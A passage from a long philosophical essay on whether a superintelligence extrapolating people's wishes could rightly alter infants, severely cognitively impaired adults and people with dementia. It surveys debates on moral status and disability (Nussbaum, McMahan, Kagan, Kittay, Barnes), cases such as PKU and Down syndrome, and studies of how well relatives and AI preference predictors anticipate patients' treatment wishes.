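In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Nussbaum lists capabilities that a just society should secure for every citizen, including health, play, affection and practical reason. She uses the same list for people with severe impairments and bases it on a species norm, an idea of what a flourishing human life contains. One of her examples is Kittay's daughter Sesha, who cannot speak and needs help with almost everything, but is affectionate and loves music. Nussbaum thinks that if doctors could bring Sesha up to the threshold for these capabilities, society should pay for it. She does not go as far as saying the same about Down syndrome.

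The species norm explains why hardly anyone pities a dog, even though its well-being may be lower than that of a rather unhappy woman. McMahan's *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice* distinguishes an individual's level of well-being from its fortune, which is how well or badly off it is. On what McMahan calls the Species Norm Account, an individual is unfortunate if its well-being falls far below the higher levels that the mental capacities typical of its species make possible. The dog does well for a dog, but Ben falls far short of what human capacities allow, so he is unfortunate on this account. The norm would therefore give a machine a direction in which to change him.

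McMahan argues in *Radical Cognitive Limitation* that the account fails. Some human beings lack high mental capacities and even the potential for them, so these capacities can't be essential to being human. A defender who replies that human beings are supposed to have them has already decided which typical traits are good. If nearly everyone had some bad trait, nobody would say that the rare person without it had failed to realise her nature. The defender therefore can't use the norm to prove that Ben needs these capacities.

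The norm also shifts over time. Our earliest ancestors may have had minds closer to a chimpanzee's than to ours, and Ben looks less unfortunate if they count towards the human average. If our descendants become much cleverer, the norm will rise and our lives will become worse by comparison, even though nothing in them has changed. McMahan expects this change to be slow unless genetic enhancement speeds it up. A superintelligence that enhanced most of humanity could make Ana's healthy, contented parents unfortunate within a few years.

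Infants are another difficulty, because Ana is already badly off by the standard of a typical adult. A defender can compare her with other six-month-olds instead, but then a child whose mind stops developing at the age of one becomes more unfortunate every year, even if her mental life never changes. McMahan accepts that many people won't find this strange, but he thinks nobody will accept what the same standard implies about old age, when mental decline is normal. Clara's dementia at eighty is a misfortune by this standard, but it would stop being one if she lived to an age at which most people had dementia.

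Someone who agrees with Nussbaum could drop the appeal to biology and say that friendship, understanding and control over one's own life are good for anyone who can have them. This is the most convincing part of her view, but it no longer depends on Ben's species. According to McMahan, Nussbaum's earlier work drew the essential human properties from people's own judgements about what makes a life human, and she accepted that a child of two human parents might not be human. Such a theory could exclude Ben from humanity, which would make it a poor defence of his claim to a human life.

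### Genes for moral agency, and what might have been

The philosopher Matthew Liao does not require Ben to reach any standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Liao holds that anyone with the genetic basis for moral agency has full moral status, the standing that most people think ordinary adults have. Ana has this basis. Ben has it too if his impairment was caused by a lack of oxygen at birth, which would not have changed his genes.

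Liao's account therefore includes many people who have no prospect of acting on moral reasons. It also gives full status to nearly every human embryo. If Ben's impairment is genetic, someone must decide whether his genes contain the basis in a damaged form or lack it, and no clear line separates the two. It is also unclear why the basis for moral agency matters so much in a person who will never be a moral agent. Even if it does matter, it gives Ben a claim to respect but doesn't show that anyone should develop that basis into moral agency.

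Kagan (2016), in *What's wrong with speciesism?*, thinks most of us favour persons, meaning beings who are self-conscious and at least minimally rational. This is his reply to the charge that people unjustifiably favour their own species. A report of one of his lectures, the Uehiro Centre's *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, gives the example of Superman, whom nobody thinks less important because he belongs to another species. To explain why people like Ben also seem to matter more than animals with similar minds, Kagan suggests it is morally important that they could have been persons. He calls this view modal personism, but isn't confident that it can be adequately defended.

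The view fits the grief that many parents feel when an accident at birth leaves a child severely impaired. DeGrazia (2016), in *Modal Personhood and Moral Status*, accepts that a near miss can justify more regret, but doubts that it changes anyone's status. If an American football kicker's last kick of the game hits the upright and bounces out, his team's supporters may feel worse than if he had missed by a long way, but the team still gets no points for a kick that could have gone in.

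DeGrazia also compares two infants who lack the parts of the brain needed for consciousness. One has the condition because something went wrong in the womb, and the other because of genes without which he could not have existed. Only the first could have been a person, so on Kagan's view he has the higher status, although neither will ever feel anything. Two men with Ben's mind and habits would also differ in status if their impairments had these different causes. Someone who had cared for both men for years would find it very hard to see why one mattered more.

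Ana isn't a modal person by Kagan's official definition, because she can still become a person. McMahan, in *On 'Modal Personism'*, finds it impossible to believe that an infant born without most of her brain has a higher status than a healthy one. Kagan could include potential persons and let status depend partly on how close someone is, or once was, to personhood. But a late-term fetus is closer to personhood than Ben, so a late abortion might be worse than killing him.

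McMahan adds an objection from his own theory of identity, which he admits is controversial. He thinks each of us is essentially a being capable of consciousness. If Ben's brain lost the basis for personhood before consciousness began, the individual who later became conscious with that brain could never have become a person. Most severe lifelong impairments begin this early, so the view he is criticizing wouldn't cover most of the people it was meant for.

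Others doubt that the view has enough support to be worth defending. Roberts (2018), in *Pessimism About Motivating Modal Personism*, doubts that anyone will find a reason for it beyond Kagan's initial intuitions, and *Moral Status, Luck, and Modal Capacities* (2021) argues that even those intuitions support his position less than they seem to. Kagan also mentions the idea that people count more if the typical adults of their species are persons. Peter Singer, who made the original charge of speciesism, replies in *Why Speciesism is Wrong* (2016) that natural law theorists have long defended this idea and critics have long answered it.

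### What Ben himself is capable of

McMahan would judge how well off individuals are by what their own capacities and potential allow. He still thinks severe impairment limits well-being, even in ideal surroundings. If Ben had music he loves, warm water, patient carers and no strangers, McMahan thinks Ben's life would still lack knowledge, difficult achievements and intimate relationships based on deep mutual understanding, and so would contain less well-being than even a modestly good ordinary life. He admits that a narrow hedonist, who thinks only pleasure matters, could disagree. Ben would nevertheless be well off by the standard of his own capacities and potential if he reached most of the well-being they allow.

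Suppose the well-being of a typical adult can range from 0 to 100, and that of someone with Ben's mind from 0 to 30. Ben is at 24 and his neighbour, a typical adult, is at 60. Measured against the species norm, Ben is very badly off, at 24 out of 100. By McMahan's standard, Ben has 80 per cent of what is possible for him and his neighbour only 60 per cent, so Ben is more fortunate. Now suppose a cure raises Ben's upper limit to 100 and he settles at 50. His well-being has more than doubled, but by McMahan's standard he has become less fortunate, falling from 80 per cent to 50.

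McMahan proposes fortune as a standard for equality, and it works well for that purpose. By that standard, a care home should stop treating Ben as a hopeless case and find out how good his days could be. But it is no help in deciding whether to raise the limit on what he can achieve, because raising that limit also raises the level he is judged against.

For Ana the standard is more helpful. She has the potential, in the ordinary sense, for friendship and understanding, and a machine that froze her mind at six months would leave her much worse off than she could have been. This explains why diverting her development would harm her, without assuming that her species has a destiny. Her potential does not mean that others should already treat her as an adult. Joel Feinberg pointed out that having the potential for an attribute doesn't give anyone the rights that come with actually having it.

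Potential is hard to define, though. McMahan imagines that scientists insert a gene sequence into a dog, so that new tissue grows in its brain and its mental abilities increase noticeably each month. After several years the dog is a person. If this were possible, ordinary dogs would be potential persons. One could reply that a baby's potential lies within her while the dog's comes from outside, but McMahan thinks this is a difference of degree. Ana also needs years of food, company and conversation before she can reason.

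Ben would then gain the potential for personhood on the day somebody invented a treatment for him. He would go from being fortunate to being badly off, even though his life was otherwise the same, and so would every dog that the treatment could enhance. A standard based on each individual's potential works only while technology leaves most of that potential fixed, and a superintelligence might be able to change it for almost any creature.

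### Belonging to a family

Kittay's account of moral personhood doesn't require Ben to reach any level of ability. In *Love's Labor* (1999) and later work, she places the value of a human life partly in relationships of care, and stresses that everyone is some mother's child. Sesha is a daughter who gives and receives love. People who care for someone like Ben will recognise this description, because they know him as a man with tastes, moods and a place in their lives, and seldom think of him as someone who failed to become a person.

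McMahan thinks that some human beings have minds no more developed than an animal's. Kittay responds by pointing out that some people with severe impairments clearly appreciate music. McMahan accepts that if no animal can do this, such people may fall outside the category he is writing about. Ben may well be one of them, though McMahan would still ask why appreciating music should affect Ben's moral status.

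Some people have fewer close relationships than others. Joseph Saikewicz's two sisters preferred not to be involved in the decision about his leukaemia, and he surely mattered no less because of that. Kittay can answer that he was still somebody's son. But if the tie of birth is enough even when nobody acts on it, the account again depends mainly on biological origin, and no longer on the love that made it attractive.

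Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum connect relationships with abilities in another way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they give a higher moral status to anyone who, with someone bringing them up, could carry out an incomplete version of the activities typical of adult persons. When Ana babbles in reply to her mother, she may be taking part in an incomplete conversation. Ben might qualify if he waits for his carer to finish humming and then hums back. This account also excludes people with the deepest impairments, who can't carry out even an incomplete version of any such activity.

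Loving relationships don't settle whether to change someone, either. Ana's parents want her to grow up because they love her. Parents who love a man like Ben may long for a cure or be horrified by the idea, and the account gives a machine no way to choose between these responses.

Protecting Ben may not require the claim that he was meant to be someone else. Cochrane (2026), in *In defence of sentient rights*, would give equal standing and fundamental legal rights to every being that can experience its life. He is answering the legal scholar Raffael Fasel, who would extend such rights species by species so that no human being is left out. Cochrane objects that species membership has no more moral importance than eye colour. On his view, Ben has a full claim not to suffer and to have others consider his interests, whether or not he could ever have been a person. The few human beings who would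 lose rights are mainly those who have permanently lost all consciousness.

### Disability as difference

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues in *The Minority Body* (2016) that being physically disabled doesn't by itself make a person worse off. Disabled people miss out on some good things but may have access to others, and prejudice and badly designed surroundings cause much of the harm. On this "mere-difference" view, disability resembles other minority traits, such as being gay. Barnes gives great weight to what disabled people say about their lives. Many say they value being disabled, and she thinks it unfair to dismiss this as making the best of a bad situation, since we wouldn't dismiss a gay man's contentment that way.

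Barnes has good reason to limit the view to physical disability. Ben can't compare his life with one in which he talks, so his contentment shows that his life is pleasant but not what it lacks. McMahan's imagined environment is also a much harder test for someone defending Ben's condition than for someone defending a wheelchair user's, because a wheelchair user can have friendships and ambitions anywhere with suitable ramps and lifts.

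Critics say that if disability is a mere difference, it must be acceptable to make a healthy child disabled. Barnes replies that it is wrong to interfere drastically with someone's life without their consent, whether the change causes disability or removes it. If this principle applies to Ben, it protects him from a machine that intervenes too readily better than theories on which he falls short of a norm do. But it would be absurd for the same principle to stop a doctor from preventing brain damage in a newborn, so a defender must explain when a change is interference and when it is protection.

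### Whether a cure would rescue Ben or replace him

McMahan thinks his enhanced dog could survive the change, because its mind would develop gradually, as an infant's does. DeGrazia agrees, arguing that if a nonperson could never become a person, no reader of his article was ever a newborn, which is absurd. The enhanced dog would continue the same biological and conscious life. By this argument, Ben would also survive a cure, and the childhood he could then talk about would be his own.

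Survival may not be enough to make the cure good for Ben. McMahan considers a genetic therapy that would give adults with the most severe cognitive impairments normal mental capacities. He thinks they would still exist afterwards and their lives as a whole would be much better, but the psychological break would be so great that there would be little reason to treat them for their own sakes as they are now. Ben has almost nothing in common with the man who would enjoy the benefits, and can't look forward to becoming that man.

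In "Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up" (2008), Bostrom describes conditions under which someone could gain vastly greater capacities and keep their identity. He has competent adults in mind, and doesn't claim that every condition must be fully met. The table applies these conditions to Ana's ordinary childhood and to an imaginary cure that gives Ben language and reasoning over twenty years.

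| Condition | Ana's childhood | A slow cure for Ben |
|---|---|---|
| New capacities don't replace old ones or prevent their use | Mostly met | Could be met, if he can still enjoy music and warm water |
| The change is gradual | Met | Met |
| The person freely and competently chooses each step | Not at first, and more as she grows | Not at first, and more as he improves |
| Old memories and many desires and dispositions remain | She will remember nothing from six months, though some of her temperament may last | Could be met |
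| Many relationships and social ties remain | Usually met | Could be met, if the same carers stay with him |
| The change fits the person's life story and idea of themselves | She has neither yet | He may have neither yet |

Ben could do better than Ana on these tests, because he has thirty years of habits and attachments that a careful cure might preserve, while her present experiences will leave no memories. If every condition were necessary, though, no infant would survive growing up. Ben also has more to lose. Ana hasn't settled into a way of life, and she will outgrow her present one whatever anyone does. Ben's life could go on much as it is without the cure, which could leave him bored by the music that now fills his afternoons.

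McMahan's objection seems strongest against a sudden cure. If Ben fell asleep tonight and woke as a fluent speaker with new ambitions, it would be hard to say how the treatment had helped the man who fell asleep. A slow cure could begin with something directly useful to him, such as a way to show his carers where he hurts. Each improvement would have to be good for Ben as he was just before it. His carers could check that he still enjoyed the things he loved, and stop the treatment if he became distressed. As he came to understand more, he could start to take part in decisions about the treatment.

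This wouldn't make the early steps his own choice or remove the gap between Ben today and the man at the end. Stopping halfway could also be cruel if he then understood that other people ran his life but couldn't do anything about it. The benefits of the early steps would have to justify them without the later man's approval.

### Preventing phenylketonuria

About one in 10,000 to 15,000 newborns in Europe and North America has phenylketonuria (PKU), an inherited condition in which the body can't properly break down phenylalanine, a component of most proteins. Phenylalanine builds up in the blood and damages the growing brain. Without treatment, most children become severely impaired, and many have seizures. Hospitals test for PKU using a few drops of blood from the baby's heel. If doctors start a diet low in phenylalanine within the first weeks, the child usually develops normal intelligence.

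Hardly anyone argues that babies with PKU should be left to develop as their genes direct. This is a problem for anyone who identifies a child's destiny with her genes, because in PKU the genes and an ordinary diet together produce the impairment. The treatment keeps a poison away from a brain that could otherwise develop in the usual way. It doesn't enlarge the baby's mind or replace an established way of life. McMahan's appeal to an individual's own potential therefore explains the case without any species norm.

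A baby's present interest in the treatment is harder to measure. McMahan's *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009) considers a conscious fetus that will be severely impaired unless someone enhances it. The reason for enhancing it might come from its present interests, its future interests, or the thought that a world with an unimpaired adult in it is simply better. Many people assume that its present interest equals the difference in value between the two lives it could have. Suppose an ordinary life is worth 100, a severely impaired life 40, and no further life 0. On that assumption, an impaired fetus has an interest of 60 in enhancement, but a healthy fetus has an interest of 100 in not being aborted.

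People who think abortion is often permissible can't easily accept this. McMahan holds that a fetus has only weak interests, but that an injury before birth can also frustrate the stronger interests of the adult it becomes. The same reasoning applies to PKU. A newborn has little stake in her distant future, but she will live it, and even the impaired adult she would become without the diet would suffer from the seizures. Unlike the case for giving her a particular religion or career, the case for the diet doesn't depend on what kind of adult someone hopes she will become.

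Late treatment is more like Ben's case. In 1953 Horst Bickel and two colleagues reported on a two-year-old girl with PKU in Birmingham, England, who couldn't stand, walk or talk and spent her time groaning, crying and banging her head. Over several months on the diet she learned to crawl and stand, and the crying and head-banging stopped. When the doctors added phenylalanine again as a test, she began to worsen within hours. The diet came too late to give her an ordinary mind, but nobody would say that it replaced her with another child. Its first effects were good for the girl who was already there, and a cure for Ben would have to be good for him in the same way at every step.

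### A cure for Down syndrome

People with Down syndrome have an extra copy of chromosome 21, usually in every cell from conception. Most have a mild or moderate intellectual disability, so they are much less impaired than Ben, and many can say what they think of their lives. There is no cure, but for "A 'Cure' for Down Syndrome: What Do Parents Want?" (2014), Angela Inglis and colleagues asked 101 parents in a Down syndrome society in British Columbia what they would do if there were one.

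Of these parents, 41 per cent said they would cure their child, 27 per cent said they would not, and 32 per cent were unsure. Those in favour most often hoped that a cure would make their child more independent. A larger group, 61 per cent, viewed the possibility of reversing the intellectual disability positively. Some of them apparently saw the disability as something their child had and the syndrome as part of who the child was. But some of the gap could also arise because it is easier to welcome a possibility than to say one would act on it.

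The sample was small and came from a single society, whose members may differ from other parents. Even in a random sample of 101, the 41 per cent figure could easily be off by ten points. The survey shows that loving, well-informed parents disagree, but not what most parents want. A machine that followed their wishes would cure some children and leave others as they were, even though the children might be very similar.

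In "Self-perceptions from People with Down Syndrome" (2011), Brian Skotko, Susan Levine and Richard Goldstein analysed what 284 people with Down syndrome, aged 12 or over, said about themselves. They reached the participants through the mailing lists of six non-profit organisations in the United States. Nearly 99 per cent said they were happy with their lives, 97 per cent liked who they were, and 96 per cent liked how they looked.

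People who were unhappy, isolated or unable to answer were probably less likely to take part, so the true figures may be lower. They would have to be far lower to support the idea that people with Down syndrome generally need rescuing from misery. The survey had no question about a cure, and someone can like who she is and still wish arithmetic were easier. But if she likes who she is, she has a reason to care whether a treatment would change her character, and a machine could ask her about that before changing anything.

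This is one reason a cure for Down syndrome is more controversial than a diet for PKU. Parents of a newborn with PKU can prevent the damage before their child has built a life around it. A person with Down syndrome has developed with the extra chromosome from the start, and a cure at twenty would change someone with friends, preferences and opinions about herself. A cure soon after birth would avoid much of this difficulty, although her parents might still feel they were choosing a different child. Ben has a settled life too, but he can't give his opinion of the treatment. If his impairment came from undetected PKU, it would still be unclear what doctors should do for him at thirty, even though they should have prevented it when he was a week old.

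### Autistic people and infants

Yudkowsky calls his super-infants "autistic", and he groups autistic people with infants again when he imagines people who would give private universes to both. He may have used the word loosely, for a mind closed off from other people, but the grouping is a mistake. Autism is a lifelong difference in how people communicate, respond to their senses and focus their interests. An autistic woman of forty has had decades to form considered wishes, while an infant has none because her mind has only begun to develop.

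Intellectual disability is a separate condition from autism. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that, among autistic eight-year-olds in its monitoring areas who had test results, about 40 per cent had an intellectual disability. Many autistic adults work, vote, write books and bring up children, and some will have views on how to program a superintelligence.

McMahan made a related mistake in 1996, when he wrote that people born autistic can't form deep personal relations. Many autistic people have close friendships and long marriages. The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued in 2012 that when autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, the failure is often mutual. An observer who notices only the autistic person's misunderstanding may conclude that this person has no interest in other people.

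In the 1993 essay "Don't Mourn for Us", the autistic activist Jim Sinclair tells parents that autism affects a person's every experience and isn't a shell with a normal child trapped inside. To Sinclair, parents who wish for a cure are therefore wishing for a different child. Some other autistic people would welcome a cure, while others would like to be rid of only their anxiety or their pain at loud noises. A machine can apply Yudkowsky's formula to any of these people in the ordinary way, because each of them has beliefs it can correct and some idea of the person they would like to be.

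An autistic man who also had an impairment as severe as Ben's would raise the same problem for the same reason. But not speaking wouldn't by itself show that he had such an impairment, since some autistic people who don't speak can tell others what they want by typing or pointing to symbols.

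## How well can anyone predict what they would want?

Unlike a man who types or points to symbols, Ana, Ben and Clara can't tell a machine when it has misinterpreted them, so anyone who acts on their extrapolated wishes needs other evidence that the extrapolation is right.

Predictions about what a competent adult would want can be tested fairly well. Suppose that Clara, at fifty, opposes a new way of teaching reading, and a machine predicts that she would support it if she knew more. The prediction stays secret while she spends a term watching lessons and studying the results, and then somebody asks her again. A machine that passed many such tests with many people would deserve some trust about what a person would conclude from better information. But the test covers only changes that people can actually go through. Nobody can make Clara twice as clever or give her another fifty years to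 think, so the test can't check extrapolation over the long distances Yudkowsky has in mind.

Most research measures how well a relative or a program can guess what people already want, which is easier than predicting what they would want on reflection. A machine is unlikely to manage the harder task unless it does well at the easier one, but doing well at the easier one may not be enough.

### What could confirm an answer

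Clara left decades of letters, speeches and meeting minutes. A machine could build a model of her from half of them and try to predict the other half, such as what she wrote to her brother after their mother's death. Good results would show that the model of the headmistress was accurate, but not that her opinion should prevail over that of the woman in the garden. The machine would have to check that woman's likes and dislikes separately.

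Even for the headmistress, nobody can check whether a prediction of what she would want now is right. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, explain why this is true of every incapacitated patient. She can't confirm the prediction now, and she never will if doctors withhold treatment and she dies. If she recovers, the illness may have changed her, so her answer may differ from the one she would have given before. They suggest testing predictors on competent people, who say what they would want in imagined illnesses, and where possible on people who are about to lose capacity.

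Ana will be able to give her opinion in twenty or thirty years. Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026) point out in *Paediatric Preference Prediction* that her opinion could be about either what she would have chosen for the child she was, if she could have gone back and decided, or whether she is glad of what others chose. Most of the evidence researchers could collect is about whether people are glad, and an upbringing can itself make a person glad of it, as the farm did for Ana.

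Wilkinson and colleagues add that a choice can instead lead someone to prefer the alternative later. Suppose Ana will resent her parents if they make her practise the piano, and will wish they had made her practise if they don't. Even if a machine predicted both reactions perfectly, its predictions wouldn't determine what her parents should do.

The case of Hannah Jones shows how quickly a child's view can change. Jones, a British girl who had developed heart failure after treatment for leukaemia, refused a heart transplant at about twelve. Doctors respected her refusal, but she later changed her mind and had the operation, and at eighteen she said she was glad. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that having her refusal accepted may have given her room to reconsider, and that she might have kept opposing a transplant that others forced on her. If so, a prediction at twelve of what she would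 later want would have had to account for whether doctors respected her refusal.

Ben has been impaired all his life, so his present behaviour is the only direct evidence of what he would want. A program could find unimpaired people of his age and background and assume that he would want what they want if he were competent. Wilkinson and colleagues object that nobody could ever check this prediction, because Ben will never be able to endorse or reject it and no competent adult was once in his position. A lifelong impairment would also probably affect what someone values, which makes people without one a poor guide. They conclude that predicted preferences should have no formal role in decisions about people like Ben, and that carers should rely on their best interests, including their present likes and dislikes.

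More predictive power doesn't remove this obstacle. Imagine two machines that predict equally well which records Ben will enjoy, whom he will trust and when he will cry. One holds that a competent Ben would accept a risky treatment to gain language, and the other that he would refuse it. In Bayesian reasoning, a new observation changes the odds between two hypotheses according to the ratio

probability of the observation if the first is true ÷ probability of the observation if the second is true.

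Both machines give the same probability to everything Ben might do, so the ratio of those probabilities is always 1, and years of further observation wouldn't change the odds. Better data and bigger computers help most with predictions whose outcomes someone eventually sees, but no one will ever see what a competent Ben would say, even if there is a fact about it.

### How often relatives guess right

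*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), by David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler, is the standard review of how well human surrogates, the people who decide for incapacitated patients, predict what those patients would want. It covers 16 studies that used much the same method. Researchers asked patients whether they would want treatments such as a ventilator in an imagined illness, for example a coma after a stroke, and separately asked each patient's surrogate to predict the answer. Across 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the surrogates were right about 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates whom patients had chosen did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't seem to help.

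The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many patients wanted treatment. Suppose 70 out of 100 patients want it. Someone who has never met them can guess "treatment" for all of them and be right 70 times. The table compares this stranger with other invented predictors.

| Predictor | Right about the 70 who want treatment | Right about the 30 who don't | Total right | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
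| A stranger who always guesses treatment | 70 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| A stranger who guesses treatment for 70 patients at random | 49 | 9 | 58 | 0 |
| Relatives who know a little | 56 | 14 | 70 | 0.27 |
| Relatives who know a lot | 65 | 25 | 90 | 0.76 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance. If *p* is the share of predictions that are right and *c* is the share expected to be right by chance, given how often each answer comes up, then kappa = (*p* − *c*) ÷ (1 − *c*). It is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for someone who knows nothing about the individual. The first stranger and the relatives who know a little both score 70, so accuracy alone doesn't distinguish them. But the stranger gets every refusal wrong. The relatives recognise nearly half of the refusals but would deny treatment to 14 people who wanted it.

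Patients' answers in real surveys can be even more lopsided. A study of hypothetical strokes, also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, included a choice between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment. Surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly in 96 per cent of 200 pairs, but 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so always guessing yes would have been right 97.5 per cent of the time. The surrogates recognised only one of the five patients who would have refused, and kappa was 0.18. In another scenario, about joining a clinical trial, kappa was −0.02, slightly worse than chance.

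Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, found something similar among 667 people over fifty in Switzerland. If they were incapacitated and unlikely to recover, 94.6 per cent said they would forgo life-prolonging treatment. Of their partners, 81.3 per cent predicted their choice correctly, 8.4 per cent predicted it incorrectly, and the rest apparently had no idea. About 91 per cent of the partners who gave an answer were right, fewer than if they had all guessed that the person would forgo treatment. Yet more than 80 per cent of respondents believed they knew their partner's treatment wishes rather well or very well. Those who felt confident did know somewhat more than those who didn't.

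*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) compares the predictions of family surrogates with those of a general rule. The rule predicts that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 per cent chance of returning to a life that includes reasoning, remembering and communicating, and would otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios where the two could be compared, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and the surrogates 78.4 per cent. These scenarios were probably easier than average, but people who had known the patient for years still did no better than a rule that used only the patient's medical situation.

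Clara's daughter can still help, because relatives and the rule may be wrong about different patients, and combining their predictions could be more accurate than using either alone. She may also know reasons that a yes-or-no question doesn't reveal, such as that her mother's horror of dependence began when she nursed an aunt. But if she says her mother would refuse antibiotics in advanced dementia, and most people say they would too, her answer is weak evidence that she has special insight into her mother's wishes.

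Studies closer to Clara's condition give similar figures. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of scenarios that include cognitive impairment, puts the median agreement between patients and surrogates at 71 per cent, with results from 33 to 100 per cent. One of its studies, from 1994, asked 50 pairs about several illnesses, including a brain disease, and found that surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate. This conflicts with the 2006 review. Perhaps only some conversations help, since a daughter who has been told "no tubes" must still guess whether her parent would want treatment for pneumonia.

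Patients can't perfectly predict their own preferences either. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most people's end-of-life preferences were stable, but about 30 per cent changed unexpectedly. A prediction of Clara's wishes at seventy could therefore be correct but not match what she would have wanted at seventy-two, even if she had never become ill.

### Predictors made from other people's answers

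In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a program called the patient preference predictor. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, they would first survey many people about their age, religion, education, experiences and general attitudes, and about the treatments they would want in various medical situations. When a patient couldn't decide, the program would find how people with similar characteristics had answered and estimate the chance that the patient would want the same treatment.

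Such a program could serve Clara, because many competent people have imagined having dementia. Shalowitz and colleagues illustrate the idea with an elderly man who has severe Alzheimer's disease and pneumonia. But the program's predictions would reflect any mistaken fears of the people surveyed.

The simple rule from 2007 predicts that people refuse life-saving treatment if they will be permanently unable to reason. That is a fair summary of how many competent adults feel about losing their minds. But Ben has never been able to reason, so the rule would predict that he refuses every life-saving treatment, even a cheap and painless one that would let him keep enjoying his music for another thirty years. A program that is accurate for the population can be badly wrong about someone like Ben, because most people know a life like his only as something they dread.

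Critics also object to using the program for patients like Clara. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* describes the complaint that a medical decision should be based on the patient's own values, not on correlations with race, age or income. If doctors withheld antibiotics from Clara because the program predicted she would refuse them, as most retired teachers would, the decision might match her choice without reflecting her reasons.

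Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, responded by proposing a personalized version. Developers would take a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text) and train it further on a person's writings and other records, so that it answered medical questions as that person would have. Clara, who has decades of speeches and letters, is an almost ideal candidate. But a headmistress writes mostly about school matters such as pupils and timetables, and writes differently to governors than to friends. The model would have to infer her view on treating pneumonia from her views on other subjects.

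One could check whether Clara's writings improved the model's predictions by giving a second copy of the model another headmistress's letters instead. If both copies predicted Clara's known opinions equally well, the predictions would reflect only what headmistresses tend to think.

Researchers have begun testing these ideas, but not yet on the people the ideas are meant for. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), by Georg Starke and colleagues, used survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants to predict whether they would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. The researchers trained one model on demographic facts, another on information a hospital would probably have, and a third on more detailed personal preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' partners, with accuracy of up to 70.6 per cent.

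In Meier and colleagues' smaller Swiss sample, from the same European survey, 63.3 per cent wanted resuscitation. If the share was similar among the 1,811, always guessing yes would have been right about 63 per cent of the time, about seven points below the best model. That gain is real but small for anyone hoping to find Clara's individual view. The partners may also have lost points for saying they had no idea, depending on how the researchers scored that answer.

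In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), 15 people aged over forty attended four workshops, where they trained an agent based on GPT-4o to speak for them. They then considered five situations, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives arguing at the bedside, and decided each time whether they would want resuscitation. They agreed with the agent 86.7 per cent of the time. The group was small and mostly well educated, so the figure could easily be much lower elsewhere, and the study didn't compare the agent with relatives. Its main aim was to find out what role people would give such an agent. Some wanted it to help them think, others to defend their wishes in a family dispute, and others to make the decision, subject to a human's approval.

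Earp and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 article that they haven't yet completed and formally tested their prototype. As grounds for optimism, they cite a study by Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) in which a language model supplied with interviews predicted people's attitudes with about 85 per cent accuracy. That figure means the model matched participants' survey answers 85 per cent as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. This is impressive for a model given a two-hour interview with each person, but all the participants were competent to be interviewed.

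Wilkinson and colleagues consider a children's version, which would predict what a young patient will want as an adult. It would be most useful for a thoughtful fifteen-year-old, who can answer questions about herself. For Ana, it would have little data beyond facts about her parents and neighbourhood, and researchers would have to wait decades to learn whether its prediction was right. Earp, Wilkinson and others have suggested that researchers first test models of how people's outlooks change on less serious forecasts, such as how people will react to exam results or new jobs, before trusting them with medical decisions. Even a model that passed those tests would have been trained on data from people who could say how they felt.

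### From a wary baby to a reserved adult

Parents often feel they can already see the adult in their baby, and long-term studies partly support them. Alva Tang and colleagues (2020) followed 165 infants into adulthood. When the children were 14 months old, researchers observed how they reacted to unfamiliar people and objects and scored their behavioural inhibition (caution and fear in new situations). Of these children, 109 completed questionnaires about their personality and lives at age 26. The more inhibited babies tended to become more reserved and introverted adults (standardised effect 0.34). They also reported somewhat poorer relationships with friends and family (−0.23) and more anxiety and depression (0.20).

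If we treat 0.34 as an ordinary correlation, inhibition in infancy accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation in adult reserve. Assuming both traits follow a bell curve, the warier of two randomly chosen babies would become the more reserved adult about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

The Dunedin study in New Zealand began later but is much larger. Examiners rated the behaviour of about 1,000 three-year-olds, and Avshalom Caspi and colleagues (2003) reported on 96 per cent of them at age 26, using the participants' descriptions of themselves and descriptions from people who knew them well. Impulsive, restless children were more likely to be easily upset as adults, and shy, fearful children tended to be less assertive. The differences between the groups were modest, and many individuals didn't fit the pattern.

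Personality becomes more stable with age. Brent Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio (2000) combined 152 long-term studies and estimated how closely people kept their rank on personality traits over about seven years. The correlation was 0.31 in childhood, 0.54 at college age and 0.74 between 50 and 70. We therefore have a much better basis for predicting what Clara will be like at seventy, from what she was like at sixty-three, than for predicting what Ana will be like at seven.

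Temperament also reveals little about a person's values. A reserved woman might be a nun, a socialist or a tax lawyer. Suppose that adult reserve had a correlation of 0.3 with some particular value, such as preferring tradition to novelty, and that infant wariness was related to the value only through reserve. The correlation between the baby's wariness and the adult's value would be 0.34 × 0.3, or about 0.1. A prediction that the warier of two babies would grow up to hold the value more strongly would then be right about 53 per cent of the time.

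Ana is six months old, less than half the age at which Tang and colleagues scored inhibition. A machine with a detailed scan of her brain might predict her temperament better than an observer who watches how she reacts to unfamiliar toys. But much of what will shape her values isn't in her brain yet. Predictions about this year are easier to check. If she seems easily frightened, her parents can introduce new people slowly and will find out within a week whether that works.

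### What Ben likes

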